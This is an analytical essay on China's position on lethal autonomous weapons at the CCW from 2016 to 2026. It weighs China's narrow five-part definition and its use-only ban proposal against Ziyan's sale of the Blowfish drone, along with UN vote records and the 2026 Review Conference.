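On 13 April 2018, seven months before the Zhuhai air show, China's delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. PAX later set the Blowfish beside that announcement. Whether the comparison is as damaging as it looks depends on what China had promised, which is hard to determine because Chinese diplomats changed their demands over the years and defined the weapons very narrowly.

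### The position from 2016 to 2022

In December 2016, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modelled on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. China doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, wrote that they could not make proportionate decisions, and foresaw difficulty in holding anyone accountable for their actions. It also expected them to make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. The usual alternative to a treaty is for each state to review the legality of its own new weapons, but China thought this inadequate because reviews differ between states and are not binding.

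China disagreed with the campaigners over the human role. It wanted a strict definition of that role and dismissed "meaningful human control" as too vague.

It offered its own definition of the weapons in a paper of April 2018, a few days before the announcement. Elsa Kania examined that paper in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). China gave LAWS five characteristics:

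- **Lethality.**
- **Autonomy**, meaning that no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination**: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect**: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target.
- **Evolution**: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

As Kania noted, China did not repeat its support for a binding protocol in this paper. It mentioned only considering how general legal norms apply, and warned against prejudging the outcome in ways that might impede AI. However, its delegation was asking for a ban by the end of the same week.

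The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked the delegation what the ban would cover. The delegation said it would cover use, but not development or production, according to the campaign coordinator's record in Wareham (2018), *Report on Activities*. The campaign still added China to its list of states calling for a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week. In its statement on the last day, published by Human Rights Watch, the campaign "warmly" welcomed China and then mentioned the limit. It also urged all countries to pass laws against the development, production and use of these weapons, so China had accepted only part of what the campaign wanted. Counting China was generous, but the campaign had good reason to want a permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list, and it had no other.

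In a July 2022 working paper, China (2022) classed autonomous weapons with all five characteristics as "unacceptable" and suggested prohibiting them, again on the model of the blinding-laser protocol. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control, a person could suspend them at any time, and they complied with the laws of war. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate this large class of weapons, although China had complained in 2016 that national reviews bound nobody.

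### China's reasons and Kania's doubts

China mainly argues that states must define LAWS before they can negotiate practical controls. The technology has both civilian and military uses, and China expected disagreements to multiply as the discussion broadened. It argued that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence and interfere with peaceful uses. China divided an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and pointed out that a machine can handle some of these stages without causing indiscriminate harm. Even a fully autonomous reconnaissance drone, for example, raises no humanitarian concern.

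Ziyan's business shows that the dual-use problem is real. The A2 has carried both mortar shells and supplies for mountain villages, and software that recognises a person in infrared would also be useful to a rescue team. In April 2018 the campaign responded to this problem by defining the weapons by their "critical functions", the selection and attack of targets, and excluding all other autonomy. This definition addresses most of the concern, because a company inspecting power lines has no use for software that decides when to release a shell.

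Kania read China's position as "strategic ambiguity". She pointed out that on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a coming contest to test fully autonomous drone swarms. She concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons. The Chinese military has a doctrine of "legal warfare", which treats international law as a way to constrain opponents. Kania suggested that by backing a ban, China might hope to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue, while keeping its own options open.

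The contest is good evidence that China was not holding back its research, but the coincidence of dates, though striking, does little to show that China had lied. A contest is part of development, which China had just told the campaign it did not want to ban, and a swarm that flies by itself may still leave the choice of targets to a person. The suggested motive is speculation, and Kania offered it only as a possibility. She even gave a reason to doubt the worst interpretation, saying that an army that hesitates to give its own people much autonomy would hesitate even more with machines.

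Her better evidence is the definition, which excludes any weapon with a small amount of human involvement, some ability to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, or a working off switch. She wrote that banning the remaining weapons could be merely symbolic and could implicitly legitimise all the others.

### The Blowfish under rival definitions

The Blowfish illustrates how narrow China's definition is. The table compares the drone as Ziyan advertises it, assuming that a person approves each target, with a hypothetical version that a buyer has altered to bomb any vehicle it finds in a marked area.

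| China's characteristic | With human approval | With approval removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | yes | yes |
| No human control at any point | no, a person orders the attack | arguable, since a person still launches it and marks the area |
| Impossible to terminate | no evidence of this | no evidence of this |
| Indiscriminate effect | no, a person approves the target | arguable, since it attacks any vehicle but ignores other objects |
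| Evolution | no evidence of this | no evidence of this |

The advertised Blowfish clearly has one of the five characteristics. The altered version is an autonomous weapon by any ordinary understanding of the term, but the ban China proposed would not cover either version, because a weapon must have all five characteristics and nothing suggests that a Blowfish learns new abilities in the field. The requirement to evolve would probably exempt nearly every weapon now described as autonomous, presumably including the radar-hunting Harpy.

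The requirement of indiscriminate effect is also odd because a ban limited to indiscriminate weapons would mostly duplicate the laws of war. A weapon that kills regardless of its target breaks the principle of distinction, under which armies may attack only military targets, and China accepted in 2016 that this principle governs LAWS.

The campaign that PAX co-founded uses a much broader definition, which Wareham gave as systems that operate without meaningful human control in identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. The altered Blowfish clearly meets this definition, and the advertised one might, depending on how much the operator knows. According to the statement that Human Rights Watch published, the campaign wants human control over each attack. An operator who sends ten helicopters to attack with one order has probably exercised that control after studying all ten targets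 on video, but not after seeing ten dots labelled "vehicle". Ziyan has not published what its operators see, so it is unclear whether the advertised Blowfish meets the campaign's definition, though it clearly does not meet China's.

Chinese officials had a broader concept available. Kania quoted a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms that defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The advertised Blowfish fits that description fairly well. This doesn't show that China contradicted itself, because a drone can be an "artificial intelligence weapon" without qualifying as LAWS, but it suggests that the diplomats chose their narrower wording deliberately.

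The sale of a Blowfish therefore breaks no commitment that China has stated. The serious objection is to China's definition, and the 2022 proposal strengthens that objection by leaving a gap between "unacceptable" weapons, which it would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which it would regulate. A Blowfish that attacks without approval is not "acceptable", since it is not always under human control, but it is not "unacceptable" either, since it lacks some of the five characteristics. China proposed nothing for weapons in between, where most real autonomous weapons are likely to be. Even the advertised Blowfish may not be "acceptable", because no published description confirms that an operator can suspend an attack at any time.

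### What a use-only ban would leave alone

Even with a definition that covered the altered Blowfish, China's position would have a second limit, because it would ban only the weapon's use. Under such a ban, Ziyan could still design and build the drone and show it at arms fairs, and the Chinese army could stockpile it and train with it. The Emirati army could do the same, and the ban would bind it in wartime only if the Emirates had joined the treaty. No government would break the rule until the drone attacked someone, and by then an army that had bought and practised with it would have strong reasons to go on using it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production, and several countries built up large stocks, which a separate convention outlawed only in 1993.

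The best defence of a use-only ban is that a ban on development would be very hard to enforce. If human approval is one software setting, a company can develop almost every part of an autonomous weapon without breaking the ban. Inspectors would have to read the code, and the company could change it after they left. But a use-only ban has much the same problem, because wreckage and video of an explosion do not show whether a person authorised the attack.

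China's position is least clear on exports. China cited the blinding-laser protocol as a model in both 2016 and 2022. Article 1 of that protocol bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and bans parties from transferring them to any state or non-state entity. The protocol does not ban developing or producing them. A protocol on autonomous weapons with the same terms would therefore allow Ziyan to build a covered drone but not to sell it to Abu Dhabi.

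China told the campaign that its ban was limited to use. Wareham recorded that it excluded development and production, but the record does not mention transfer. The delegation may not have thought about exports, or it may have meant to leave them out. Chinese diplomats did not settle whether the ban covered exports in the 2016 or 2022 papers either. This question matters more than any other for the Blowfish, because the drone's importance in this debate comes from foreign sales.

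The laser protocol also shows how a treaty can deal with dual-use technology, because it covers only lasers designed to blind. Armies may keep laser rangefinders and target designators, even though these might blind someone by accident. States could draw a similar line for drones, but it would be easier to evade. A laser's power to blind depends largely on its hardware, whereas Ziyan could export a Blowfish that requires human approval and let the buyer remove that requirement later in software. A useful transfer ban would have to cover software updates and technical help as well as the drone itself.

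### Abstentions, and the 2026 Review Conference

While the Geneva talks continued, supporters of new rules also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where votes on non-binding resolutions show states' positions. Stop Killer Robots described the 2023 text as the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. The votes have been lopsided ever since, including some in the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament texts before the Assembly does.

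| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | abstained |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | abstained |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | abstained |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | not against |

The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* lists China among the abstainers, along with the United Arab Emirates, the likeliest foreign buyer of the Blowfish. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists China among the abstainers in 2024. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* is an official account of the 2025 vote. The 2025 resolution asked CCW members to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". On the same day, China neither opposed nor abstained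 on a looser resolution about military AI in general, which called only for informal exchanges. It is unconfirmed whether China abstained again or voted in favour in October 2026.

China's preference for the CCW may explain the abstentions. In its *Working paper* (2025), dated four days before the December vote, China called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for discussing LAWS, stressed consensus, and supported continued talks in the Group of Governmental Experts. It did not repeat its call for a ban on use. It also listed the "irresponsible transfer" of conventional weapons among the causes of regional tension, without naming anyone, but probably did not mean its own exports.

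The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, was the best chance in years to begin negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026) described two plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

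In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, described how the proposed text shrank. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed passages. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status.

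The agreement extends the talks by two years, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Even the limited ban that China requested in 2018 is no closer, since the new mandate does not mention prohibitions. Løvold blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome. It is unclear what China argued for in the closed meetings.

### The charge of hypocrisy

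In China's defense, other military powers promised less. Wareham recorded that in April 2018 France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law on these weapons. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council to ask for a ban of any kind. A government that wants everyone to give up a weapon also doesn't have to give it up first, alone. American officials are in a particularly weak position to complain, because the United States also voted against the December 2025 resolution and, by Løvold's account, helped to weaken the 2026 text.

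The same comparison can also be made with Pakistan, which was on the campaign's list of states calling for a ban months before AFP reported that it was in talks to buy the Blowfish. If a person approves each attack, a state can consistently want to ban autonomous weapons while buying or selling the drone.

Still, the reply is weaker than it was in 2018. China abstained on the December 2025 resolution, while France and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained. China also risked little with its original announcement. Open opposition from five other states made a protocol unlikely under the consensus rule, and the narrow definition meant that any protocol would have restricted China very little.

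China therefore did not break its word by letting Ziyan sell the Blowfish. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger if it means that China gets credit for supporting a ban that would affect almost no existing weapon. China could answer that charge by dropping the requirement that a weapon have all five characteristics, and by stating whether its ban would cover exports, as the laser protocol does.
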